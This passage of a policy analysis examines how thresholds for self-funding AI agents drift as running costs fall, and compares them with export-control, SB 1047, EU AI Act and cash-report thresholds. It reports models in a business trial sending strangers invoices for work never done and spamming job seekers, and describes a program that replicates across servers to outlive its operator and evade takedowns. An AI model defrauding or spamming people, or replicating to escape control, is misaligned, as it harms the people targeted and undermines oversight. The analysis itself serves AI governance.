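Let R be an agent's income and U its upkeep. If income falls by a factor of m and upkeep by a factor of k, the share of upkeep that the agent covers becomes

```
(R / m) / (U / k) = (R / U) × (k / m)
```

The share stays the same only if m = k, so a break-even test doesn't drift if income falls in the same proportion as upkeep.

An agent that earns $400 and needs $1,000 covers 40% of its upkeep. If its upkeep falls to $200 and its income falls to $80, it still covers 40%, so the test is as hard to pass as before. With upkeep at $200, the agent breaks even if its income halves to $200, and covers its upkeep twice over if its income stays at $400. If its income falls to $40, it covers only 20%, so the test is harder to pass.

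Strong competition could push prices down in step with costs, and the test would then stay about as hard to pass. But this requires each agent's income to fall in step with its costs, not just the average. Suppose two agents each earn $500 and each need $1,000 for upkeep. Upkeep then falls fivefold, to $200 each, and their combined income also falls fivefold, from $1,000 to $200. If one agent has loyal customers and takes the whole $200, it breaks even, although total income and upkeep fell by the same proportion.

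Income that doesn't depend on competing sellers, such as interest or the proceeds of fraud, tends to fall more slowly than costs, so a very unprofitable agent can cross the threshold just by waiting. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* puts the agent in Poland roughly 125 times short of covering its costs. An agent with that gap and a steady income would break even in three years if all its costs fell fivefold a year, a little under two years if they fell 13-fold, nine and a half years if they fell 40%, and 67 years if they fell 7%. It would do so without getting any better at finding customers. The real agent would need longer, because the only cost its developer reported was the server, which doesn't get cheaper when tokens do, and the figure of 125 includes only about two weeks of that cost.

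How long an agent takes to pay for itself depends heavily on what happens to its income. If its costs fell fivefold a year, it would need three years with steady income, but six if its income fell 2.2-fold a year. If its income also fell fivefold a year, it would never pay for itself.

Income can also fall faster than costs. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracks services that agents sell through automated payment systems. In the week to 1 December 2026, it recorded 34% fewer payments than in the week before. Even a 13-fold yearly fall in costs is only about 5% a week. The drop may not reflect typical sellers, because the figures count payments rather than dollars, and a single service made about 70% of them. Most of these sellers have little income to lose. Over 30 days, the 96,056 services with recorded use handled calls worth $74,931 at list price, an average of 78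 cents each, which is too little to pay for a server however far token prices fall.

### Whether drift is a fault

The case for leaving a break-even test alone is that it keeps measuring a sponsor's control, because an agent that needs less money is harder to stop by not paying. A gift of $10,000 would keep an agent running for ten months if its upkeep were $1,000 a month, and for almost 11 years if its upkeep were $77 a month. More people can also afford to start an agent with low upkeep and forget about it. Qu and colleagues argue that the threat of legal liability may not deter people who act out of ideology, malice or curiosity, particularly when an agent costs little to deploy. If falling costs put more agents beyond a sponsor's control, a rule about sponsors' control ought to include more agents.

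This argument has merit, but it weakens as upkeep falls. For most people, an agent that needs $1,000 a month is a real expense and one that needs $77 is not. The drop from $77 to $6 matters much less, since someone willing to pay $6 could usually find $77. Over that last drop, the test admits less and less capable agents, with little change in how hard they are to cut off. A hosting company can also still switch off the agent's server, however cheap tokens become.

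The case against drift is that a test no longer indicates danger once trivial programs can pass it. EternalSeedBox contains no language model, but its few fixed rules were enough to keep it going when Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied it with income in a second simulation. It kept between about 40 and 80 servers running for most of 510 days, starting 268 copies while 190 servers died. That met the literal terms of every wording in the table that doesn't name a large sum. The simulation set its income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments got lost. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave open whether anyone would pay for the service in reality.

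A break-even test would include a video-sharing script but exclude all seven of the leading models in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each model got a computer, $300 and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had used about $2,800 of inference. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them.

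The trial lasted only three days, and several of the models were inactive for most of it, but Qwen's result suggests how arbitrary the threshold for self-funding can be. The average inference bill was about $400 per model. Bottleneck Labs cancelled Qwen's invoices, but if one recipient in 30 had paid, assuming equal invoices, Qwen would have covered a bill of that size, and the same conduct would have counted as self-funding.

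One argument for accepting the drift is that trivial programs aren't always harmless. EternalSeedBox's designers want it to keep material online despite takedown demands and to outlive its operator. Its copies also evolve a little. Each inherits a slightly altered setting for how much money to keep in reserve, and later in the simulation the less cautious half multiplied about 50% faster while income was flowing. Qu and colleagues compare self-funding agents to early malware and botnets, which were rare and simple but had lasting effects.

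The disagreement depends a lot on what happens once the rule applies. If an agent's owner only has to register it and name someone who can switch it off, including a program like EternalSeedBox seems right, and drift does little harm beyond the extra paperwork. If the rule stops a company from releasing a model, drift soon makes the rule unworkable, since almost any model could run something that earns $6 a month. A drafter who wants to block releases therefore needs to test for something besides solvency.

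### Adding a minimum capability

The obvious fix is to require an agent to cover its upkeep from its income and to have at least a stated level of ability. This excludes EternalSeedBox. It doesn't help with the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial, because an added condition can only exclude more agents, and a capable agent that loses money is already excluded.

The first difficulty is choosing the threshold's level, because the published figures are far apart. METR's 2024 protocol scored an agent by the length of the tasks it could do, measured by how long they take a person. METR judged that a score under one hour was unlikely to mean a substantial risk of catastrophe, which it defined as a risk above 0.1%. It called this bound very conservative and had no recommendation for higher scores that it felt it could defend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the ability needed for autonomous replication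 at tasks lasting weeks, and cites GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on a related measure, as well below that level. A rule set at one hour would cover GPT-5, while a rule set at weeks would not come close to covering it. The lower figure marks where concern might begin and the higher one where the ability is supposed to exist, but a drafter still has to pick a number somewhere between them.

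A single score can also put agents in the wrong order. METR's protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level before. It averages the agent's success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The score in hours is

```
H = 4^L / 60
```

METR describes some hypothetical agents. One succeeds on 70% of day-long tasks and never on anything longer, and it scores 8.2 hours. Another is less reliable on short tasks but completes 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones, and it scores 2.8 hours. With a floor of four hours, the rule would exclude the second agent, even though it is the only one of the two that can finish a month-long task. METR's example of such a task is finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm to turn the network into a botnet.

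When an ability scale is based on many benchmarks, removing suspect ones can change the distances between models a lot while barely changing their order, as with Zhu's price index. A floor set at "at least as capable as" a named model would probably survive a change of benchmarks because it relies only on the ranking, but a floor set a certain distance below the best model might not.

Token prices can still affect the floor through the test used to measure it. METR's protocol gives an agent a computing budget worth at least twice what a person would cost for the same task. For a task that takes a $60-an-hour worker two hours, the budget is at least $240. If token prices fall to a fifth, $240 buys five times as many tokens, and an unchanged model may well score higher. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which expresses how cost-effectively agents solve problems as a sum of money,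 according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a sensible way to compare agents with human workers, but using it as the floor for this rule would bring back the drift that the floor was supposed to remove. A budget set in tokens avoids this drift but favours models that reason briefly.

Even a perfectly measured ability floor limits drift in only one direction. It keeps out agents below the stated ability, but the price of that ability keeps falling, and so does the income an agent at the floor needs to pay for itself. The floor also excludes fewer agents every year. A floor set at 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 would have admitted GPT-5.6 Luna, a very cheap model, by mid-2026. Keeping the floor meaningful therefore means raising it from time to time.

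Adaptation may be the most relevant ability. EternalSeedBox rents every server through one marketplace, and if that company changed its software interface, the whole fleet would be unable to renew its leases. An agent that could find another supplier would be much harder to get rid of. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* includes adaptation in its threshold, requiring a system to cope with "reasonable distributional shifts", such as a website closing, a new kind of identity check or a competitor taking its customers. The author admits that "reasonable" is loose and offers two guides. The changes should be ones to expect within a year, and making them should cost society well under $1 billion. The second guide puts a fixed sum of money back into the definition.

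The post suggests replacing such judgments with concrete tasks and limiting the share an agent may pass, for instance to half. The easier tasks include setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server. EternalSeedBox already does something similar by following a script, creating a wallet for each copy and installing its own code. Harder tasks, such as building a booking website for a client who would pay about $2,000, make it much easier to tell an agent from a script. But the author thinks a system could fail some of these and still support and copy itself. A strict pass mark would then miss some of the agents the rule is for, and loosening it would bring back some that the rule was meant to leave out.

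## How other technical and money thresholds were kept current

Any threshold written as a number can go out of date, and governments have been revising such numbers for decades. Their records show who could change a threshold, how long it took and what went wrong in the meantime. American export controls on computers are an especially useful example because computers improved so quickly.

### Export limits on fast computers

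The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, since a machine bought to forecast the weather could also help to design nuclear weapons. For years it set the licensing limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the limit back to 1992, when it was 195 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had counted as a supercomputer's in 1992.

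The table shows how the limit changed. The limit varied by country from 1996, and the figures from that year are for civilian buyers in a group that included China, India and Russia. Military buyers in those countries had lower limits until 2000. Weighted teraflops (WT) replaced MTOPS in 2006.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
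| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| June 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| 2012 | 3.0 WT |
| By 2016 | 8.0 WT |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT |
| September 2017 | 16 WT |
| 2018 | 29 WT |
| March 2023 | 70 WT |

Two of these dates are inferences. The 2012 rule raised the limit from 1.5, a level that probably dates from the change recorded in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). The 2018 rule raised it from 16, which probably dates from the change recorded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017).

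The limit rose almost a thousandfold from 1992 to 2002, doubling about once a year. From 2006 to 2023 it rose 93-fold, doubling about every two and a half years.

The Commerce Department couldn't make these changes alone. In 1994 it needed the agreement of Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) set the limit at 1,500 MTOPS while noting that the United States was still pressing for 2,000. The United States later negotiated limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that revise a shared export control list each year by consensus. The US government then has to send Congress a justification and wait before the new limit takes effect. The wait was six months under a 1997 law, and 60 days by 2006.

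A new limit could take more than a year to come into effect. The one that Wassenaar members agreed on in December 2005 took less than five months, but the one they agreed on in December 2009 did not take effect until June 2011, and the one from December 2021 did not take effect until March 2023.

Officials mostly based each new limit on the machines that were about to become common. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular type of server with 32 new Intel Itanium processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) justified doubling the limit by pointing to new eight-core processors. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) also left room for a few years' growth, because servers with the latest processors would probably have passed the old limit.

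GAO, the office that audits the federal government for Congress, objected to this way of choosing. Its *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, the government had relied mainly on a forecast that 32-processor servers would become widely available in early 2002, and GAO found the increase "not adequately justified". GAO had complained earlier that officials looked at which computers were available instead of which were dangerous.

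That complaint is fair, because a computer that could help design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, far below the later limits. The government raised the limit because it no longer thought it could or should keep such machines from foreign buyers, not because they had become harmless. Someone who loosens a self-funding threshold because too many agents have crossed it would be making a similar concession.

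### Replacing the unit of measurement

In 2000 GAO reported that people had linked computers below the 28,000 MTOPS limit into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS. Raising the limit to 70,000 wouldn't have solved the problem, because the government's own computer experts considered MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure of performance.

In November 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. The government raised the MTOPS limit six more times before replacing the measure in April 2006. The change took so long partly because nobody could agree on a better measure, and supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. Congress had also written requirements based on MTOPS into law. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because of that law.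 In 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's MTOPS requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains what was wrong with MTOPS. It counted simple operations that cheap processors did for sound and video, which could overstate a computer's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from machines with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for military research. The replacement counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors three times the weight:

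```
WT = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × P
```

V is the combined peak speed of the vector processors and P is the combined peak speed of all the others, both in trillions of operations per second. At the limit of 0.75 WT, an exporter needed a licence for a vector machine faster than about 0.83 trillion operations per second, or for a non-vector machine faster than 2.5 trillion.

Officials did not use a single rate to convert limits from the old unit, MTOPS, to the new one, WT. The main limit of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 WT. At that rate, a separate limit of 28,000 MTOPS would have become 0.11 WT, but officials set it at 0.002. For limits like this one, they looked for a chip whose speed matched the old limit, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, was about the speed of an Intel 386, so the 386's score became the new limit. This seems a sensible way to change units, because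 people can check which real machines are above or below the limit.

The 2006 rule also corrected an outdated exemption. Officials had to notify Congress before licensing certain exports to countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, but computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt. The exemption made sense when the main controls began at 260 MTOPS. After that threshold rose to 2,000 in 1998, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify, but the 500 figure stayed in the regulations until 2006. The bureau admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limit.

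Even a limit that was revised often could be revised late. When the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit to 29 WT in 2018, it estimated that exporters would file 600 more licence applications a year unless the limit rose again the following year. But the next increase didn't take effect until March 2023.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so its thresholds never took effect, but the way they changed during drafting is instructive.

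An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less computation if developers could expect them to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model would have in 2024. An amendment then removed this second route and added a cost condition. According to the LessWrong post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing.

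The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the $100 million threshold in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would buy more computation over time. The bill's only automatic adjustment would have made this worse by raising the threshold with inflation every year from 2026.

Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, cloud computing gets 30% cheaper each year, and inflation is 3%.

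| Years later | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost limit after inflation | Computation needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | $103 million | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | $109 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | $116 million | 6.9 × 10^26 |

After five years, a developer could use almost seven times as much computation without coming under the law. Most of that increase comes from cheaper computing, though the inflation adjustment also raises the limit by about 16%. The limit would have had to fall to $17 million to keep covering the same training runs.

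According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency would have been able to revise the computation limit from 2027, but not the dollar limit. In this example, the agency could have done little to widen the law, because a model had to meet both conditions and lowering the computation limit wouldn't have brought in any model that cost less than $100 million. The agency could only have narrowed the law, by raising the computation limit above what $100 million would buy.

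The bill had separate limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. At the prices in the example, that many operations cost $30 million at first, so the computation limit would have been stricter. The cost limit would have become stricter in a little under three years. A rule that combines two conditions can therefore start to drift some time after it takes effect, when the other condition becomes the stricter one.

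Adjusting the limit for inflation makes sense if the aim was to exempt developers too small to afford the paperwork, since the limit should then rise with salaries and legal fees. It is the wrong adjustment if the aim was to keep covering models that need a given amount of computation.

The earlier wording would have drifted in the opposite direction. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, a developer could match the 2024 standard after three years with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which would cost around $1.3 million at the prices above. The law would have kept covering the same ability, but it would also have covered many more developers, including some with very small budgets. A break-even test has a similar problem, because it covers less capable agents as upkeep falls.

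### The EU AI Act and SB 53

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold for training computation, with no cost condition. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many people use it.

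The Commission can change the number without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but the Commission decides when one is necessary.

Those reasons could support either raising or lowering the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, so a Commission that wanted to regulate only the leading models would raise it. As with export controls, the right direction depends on whether the threshold is meant to track danger or identify the few most advanced systems.

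California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The original bill had no revenue condition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment added one at $100 million to protect smaller startups. According to a later analysis by the same committee, the bill's backers raised it to $500 million to answer opponents and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

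The final law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions in light of new technology and research. The department can't make the changes itself, so the legislature has to pass a new law each time. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let an agency change the computation limit by regulation if a board approved the change first.

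The SB 53 arrangement has the advantage that elected politicians decide who the law covers. But a yearly recommendation may achieve little if the legislature is busy or divided. The first recommendation isn't due until the start of 2027, so there is no record yet of how often legislators follow the department's advice.

### Cash reports and merger notices

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The threshold has not changed since it was set in 1970, according to The Washington Times (2025). If it had risen with consumer prices, it would now be more than $80,000. Inflation has therefore extended a rule meant for unusually large sums to much smaller ones in real terms.

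The Streamline Act in the Senate and a matching House bill would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Even $30,000 would restore less than half of the original value. In a letter of 9 June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the current thresholds outdated and complained that a proposed reform of the reporting system had left them out. The following month, the head of FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports, told lawmakers that the Treasury might take steps to raise them (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The threshold was still $10,000 then.

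The Treasury can change the amount by regulation, without waiting for Congress. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires it to review the reporting thresholds, and to repeat the review at least every five years for a decade, but lets it decide whether to change them.

The threshold for reporting mergers, by contrast, is updated by a formula set in law. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before completing large mergers. In 2000 Congress set the main threshold at $50 million and required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year from 2005, based on changes in gross national product. This leaves the commission little to decide. The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025 and rose to $133.9 million in February 2026.

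Gross national product grows with output as well as prices, so this threshold tracks the size of the economy. If it had followed consumer prices, it would be below $90 million. Congress had to choose what the threshold should track before it could leave the yearly changes to a formula. The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did in 2010 (from $65.2 million to $63.4 million) and in 2021.

### What carries over to a self-funding test

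Indexing a self-funding threshold to general inflation would be close to useless, because it would raise the threshold while running costs fell. At 3% inflation, a threshold of $1,000 a month would rise to $1,061 in two years. If running costs fell fivefold a year, an agent that had needed $1,000 a month would need $40 by then.

A formula based on AI prices would at least move the threshold in the right direction, but no measure of those prices is comparable to gross national product. Official statisticians publish that figure on a regular schedule, and it usually changes by only a few percent a year. Estimates of how fast AI prices fall come from researchers and companies, and range from 7% to 13-fold a year depending on what they measure. They can also change a lot after publication, as Zhu's did when one month of data was removed. A law that used Zhu's index would have covered different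 agents after the revision.

AI costs and the export limit also change at different speeds. When the limit was rising fastest, it doubled about once a year, so a rule that arrived a year late was wrong by roughly a factor of two. The 2023 limit took 15 months from agreement to effect. If AI costs fell 13-fold a year, they would drop about 25-fold in that time. Even at Zhu's 40% a year, they would fall by almost half.

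AI prices also change suddenly. If the example agent had been earning $200 a month on GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, it would have been $101 a month short of covering its upkeep on 29 July and $96 a month ahead the next day, when OpenAI cut Luna's price. An exporter can check a computer's rated speed against the limit once, before shipping, because that speed doesn't change after the sale, whereas another company's decision could move an agent's owner across a break-even threshold overnight.

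The experience with clusters is relevant to thresholds based on a fixed sum. Ten agents that each earn $200 a month would each stay below a $2,000 limit, even if one person ran them all. Splitting income this way is less useful for avoiding a break-even test, because each agent has its own running costs to cover.

The hardest problem may be political. A self-funding threshold set at a fixed income would need to come down as agents get cheaper to run, which would put new duties on people who were previously exempt and would have an obvious reason to resist. Every change to the export limit in the table was an increase, and the computer industry had been asking for higher limits. Of the thresholds covered here, only the one for mergers went down. It fell by a few percent under a formula, so no official had to propose the cut.

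## Keeping a self-funding threshold up to date

A drafter doesn't need an official index of AI prices to keep a self-funding threshold current. It is enough to pay for the same work again at each review and see how much the cost has changed. This fixed set of tasks is called a reference workload, and the procedure has six steps:

1. State which agents the threshold should catch.
2. Choose a reference workload and the minimum result that counts as acceptable.
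3. Find the cheapest available way to reach that result, including open-weight models.
4. Compare the cost with the cost at the last review.
5. Change the threshold in the same proportion.
6. Publish the data and the reasons.

A rule that compares an agent's income with its upkeep has no dollar figure to change in step 5. Under such a rule, assessors can still use the reference workload to estimate upkeep for agents whose bills they can't see, such as those running on a home computer.

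### Deciding what the threshold should catch

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. For self-funding, the concern is an agent that nobody can stop by refusing to fund it, and officials can measure its receipts and bills. If the rule states only a dollar figure, without the reason for it, later reviewers can't tell whether to change the figure when prices fall.

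A threshold's purpose can also determine whether it should rise or fall. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the European Commission's research centre on the EU AI Act's threshold for training computation. The paper treated better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, but society's growing defences against a given AI ability and regulators' limited staff as reasons to raise it. It recommended raising the threshold tenfold so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

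How to update a self-funding threshold also depends on its purpose. If the aim is to identify agents that no longer need a sponsor, the threshold should fall as running costs fall. If an agency can investigate only 50 agents a year and wants the biggest earners, it should set the threshold at the income of the fiftieth-highest earner, regardless of token prices.

### Pricing the reference workload

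The tasks should resemble the agents' work, with long histories and tool calls. It makes sense to publish only a few as examples, since developers may train models on anything public. Some tasks will still go out of date. A reviewer who replaces them can keep costs comparable across reviews by pricing the old and new sets on the same day. Suppose the old set costs $200 that day and the new one costs $300. If the new set costs $150 at the next review, costs have halved since then.

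The minimum might be that customers, or judges standing in for them, accept 80% of the jobs. With 120 tasks, a model that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run will usually score between about 73% and 87%. A reviewer who tries many cheap models is likely to find one that passes by luck, so they should test it again on new tasks.

The threshold can fall or rise depending on how demanding this standard is. Suppose the workload is a month of the example agent's work, and the cheapest acceptable model in June 2026 was GPT-5.6 Luna, which put upkeep at $301. From late September, GPT-6 Luna could do the work for about $78, assuming the same token use and failure rate, so a $1,000 threshold would drop to about $260. If the standard had been low enough to admit DeepSeek V4 Flash, June's cost would have been about $68 at that model's launch price. Its replacement, V4.1 Flash, costs $77, so a review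 based on the two DeepSeek models would have raised the threshold from $1,000 to about $1,120.

The cheapest route has to be one that an agent could use for the whole month. Otherwise a single hosting company could lower everybody's threshold with a week-long promotion. A reviewer could count only prices that have been on offer for 30 days, from sellers who would supply the full workload. The rule also has to specify how to treat hardware already bought, because that choice can change the upkeep from $152 to $41.

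Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, show how much narrow accounting can leave out. The $6 million budget often quoted for DeepSeek-V3, for example, excludes the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs V3 learned from. A cost report for an agent could similarly omit failed attempts or the tokens its subagents used. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that justify every estimate, and official guidance on how large an error is tolerable.

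Reviewers should rerun the workload instead of multiplying old token counts by new prices. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the newer model cost less overall despite its higher token price. An estimate using the old token count and the new price would have wrongly shown the cost tripling.

A month of the example agent's work costs $1,416 in inference on GPT-6.2 Astra, so running the same work on ten models would cost less than $15,000 even if all were that expensive. Judging the results would probably take more effort. At 15 minutes each, checking 1,200 results would take 300 hours. A reviewer can save money by starting with the models that look cheapest per job and stopping once the remaining ones are clearly more expensive than one that has passed.

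### Resetting the number and publishing the reasons

The new threshold is

```
new threshold = old threshold × cost now / cost at last review
```

The formula can also raise the threshold if costs rise. A reviewer can reasonably ignore changes of a few percent because they are smaller than the measurement error.

Publishing the token counts, dated prices, failure rates and calculations lets other people check the result and makes a failure to update it harder to hide. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system of "guided discretion", borrowed from bank regulation, for overseeing AI that companies use internally. A regulator would have to respond in public to a standard measure of how fast AI is advancing, but would keep the final decision. For a self-funding threshold, the measure could be the latest cost of the reference workload, so an agency that left the threshold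 unchanged after costs had halved would have to explain why.

The agency could also publish a forecast. Erben and colleagues suggest non-binding ranges for future limits, so that developers aren't surprised by a new limit in the middle of training a model. If costs seem likely to fall between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, the agency would forecast that a threshold of $1,000 today will be between $277 and $447 in six months. Someone whose agent earns $400 would know that the rule might soon apply and have time to prepare.

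### How often to review

Suppose costs fall at a continuous yearly rate g. After t years, a threshold that was right at the start is too high by a factor of e^(gt). If the drafter can tolerate an error of a factor of m, the longest acceptable interval between reviews is

```
t = ln(m) / g
```

For a k-fold yearly fall, g is ln(k). A 13-fold fall gives g = 2.56, and a 40% fall gives g = 0.51. The table shows the interval for several rates and tolerances.

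| Yearly fall in costs | Error of up to 1.5 times | Error of up to 2 times | Error of up to 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 1.1 months | 1.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 13-fold | 1.9 months | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 5-fold | 3.0 months | 5.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 40% | 9.5 months | 16 months | 33 months |
| 7% | 5.8 years | 9.9 years | 20 years |

The top row shows the rate that Roodman and Bye found for abilities that had just become available. Their rate for abilities two years old was 4.7-fold a year, which allows 5.4 months between reviews at a tolerance of two. A threshold for a new kind of work may therefore need a review every two months at first and every five months later.

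Governance researchers recommend similar intervals without using this formula. Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting cost and computation thresholds every three or six months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU limit twice a year, because frontier training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, or roughly double every six months.

Any delay before a new threshold takes effect leaves less time between reviews. An EU delegated act, for example, would usually take three months to come into force. If a reviewer can tolerate a threshold that is off by a factor of two, the next review then has to follow almost immediately when costs are falling 13-fold a year, or after about two months when they are falling fivefold.

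A drafter can leave more time between reviews by setting the threshold at the right level for the middle of that period. Suppose costs fall fivefold a year and the right threshold today is $1,000. The drafter could set it at $500 and review it after ten months, when the right threshold would be about $250. It would then start at half the right level and end at twice that level. If costs didn't fall at all, $500 would still be within a factor of two. But if they fell 13-fold a year, the right threshold after ten months would be about $118, and $500 would be far too high. Because the threshold starts too low, the rule would also apply to some agents earlier than its purpose requires.

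An agent's fixed costs can make frequent reviews unnecessary. At current prices, the example agent needs $104 on GPT-5.6 Luna, of which $55 doesn't depend on tokens. Even free inference would reduce its upkeep by a factor of only 1.9. If a drafter used this agent as the reference and could tolerate a threshold that was off by a factor of two, falling token prices alone would never make a review necessary. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the fixed costs barely change the interval between reviews.

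### Reviews triggered by price cuts and new models

The formula assumes a steady decline, but costs fall in jumps. OpenAI's July price cut lowered the example agent's upkeep on Luna by a factor of 2.9 in a day. With quarterly reviews on 1 July and 1 October, a threshold based on Luna would have been nearly three times the correct level for two months.

Zhu's quality-adjusted index shows the same problem over a longer period. It fell 55% between January and December 2025, then stayed roughly flat until July 2026. Its average decline of 40% a year suggests reviewing the threshold every 16 months. If that cycle had started in January 2025, the first review would have been in May 2026, when the threshold had already been more than twice as high as it should have been for at least five months. Because the decline came from new models, reviews triggered by major releases would have caught it much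 sooner.

If the model is the same, a reviewer can check the effect of a price cut in a few minutes by applying the new prices to the token counts from the last review. A new model needs a trial on some of the tasks. The agency would run a full review only if this quick check showed that costs had changed by more than, say, 30%.

Such checks could lead to too many changes. OpenAI and Anthropic released models or cut prices almost every week in September 2026, and agent owners need time to adjust. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum gap between changes, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs. Mehta also combines the two approaches, using past trends to set the basic requirements and letting a failed safety test tighten them immediately. A drafter could set a review every six months, allow an earlier one after a large change in cost, and require at least two months between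 changes. The threshold would still be wrong after a sudden price cut, but only for a limited and predictable time.

### What the choice of index does

An agency could adjust the threshold using a published price index instead of running a reference workload. This is cheaper, but the result depends mostly on which index the agency chooses.

| Measure of price | Yearly fall | $1,000 threshold after six months |
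|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 7% | $966 |
| Quality-adjusted index, Zhu's slowest estimate | 29% | $844 |
| Quality-adjusted index, Zhu's main estimate | 40% | $775 |
| Quality-adjusted index, Zhu's fastest estimate | 59% | $641 |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | $277 |

An agent earning $500 a month would be below the threshold on the first four measures and above it on the last. The agent and its customers are the same in every row, so the choice of index effectively determines who the rule covers.

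These are averages, and an actual index could produce a different result in any half-year. Zhu's main index rose slightly in the seven months to July 2026, so a threshold tied to it would have gone from $1,000 to about $1,050. A threshold tied to Silicon Data's spending index would have done worse, rising to nearly $2,000 by late May and dropping below $1,000 again by late October. Phillips attributes the fall both to customers switching to cheaper models and to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic.

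An official price index may not use a suitable method. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in the consumer price index. If a statute tied its threshold to "the official price index for software", the threshold could barely move even as new AI models made agents much cheaper to run. An OECD index that does adjust for quality fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, close to Zhu's fastest estimate, but it covers other kinds of AI as well as text.

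The fixed-score trend is the closest of these measures to what agents pay if they can switch models, but it is based on exam questions and games. The reference workload measures the cost of the kind of work the rule covers, so an index is more useful as a check on that cost. If the workload's cost fell by half while every index stayed flat, the reviewer should look for a mistake or a temporary discount before changing the threshold.

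### Who should change the number

Even a good measurement has no effect until someone with authority uses it. The table compares five ways to keep a rule current.

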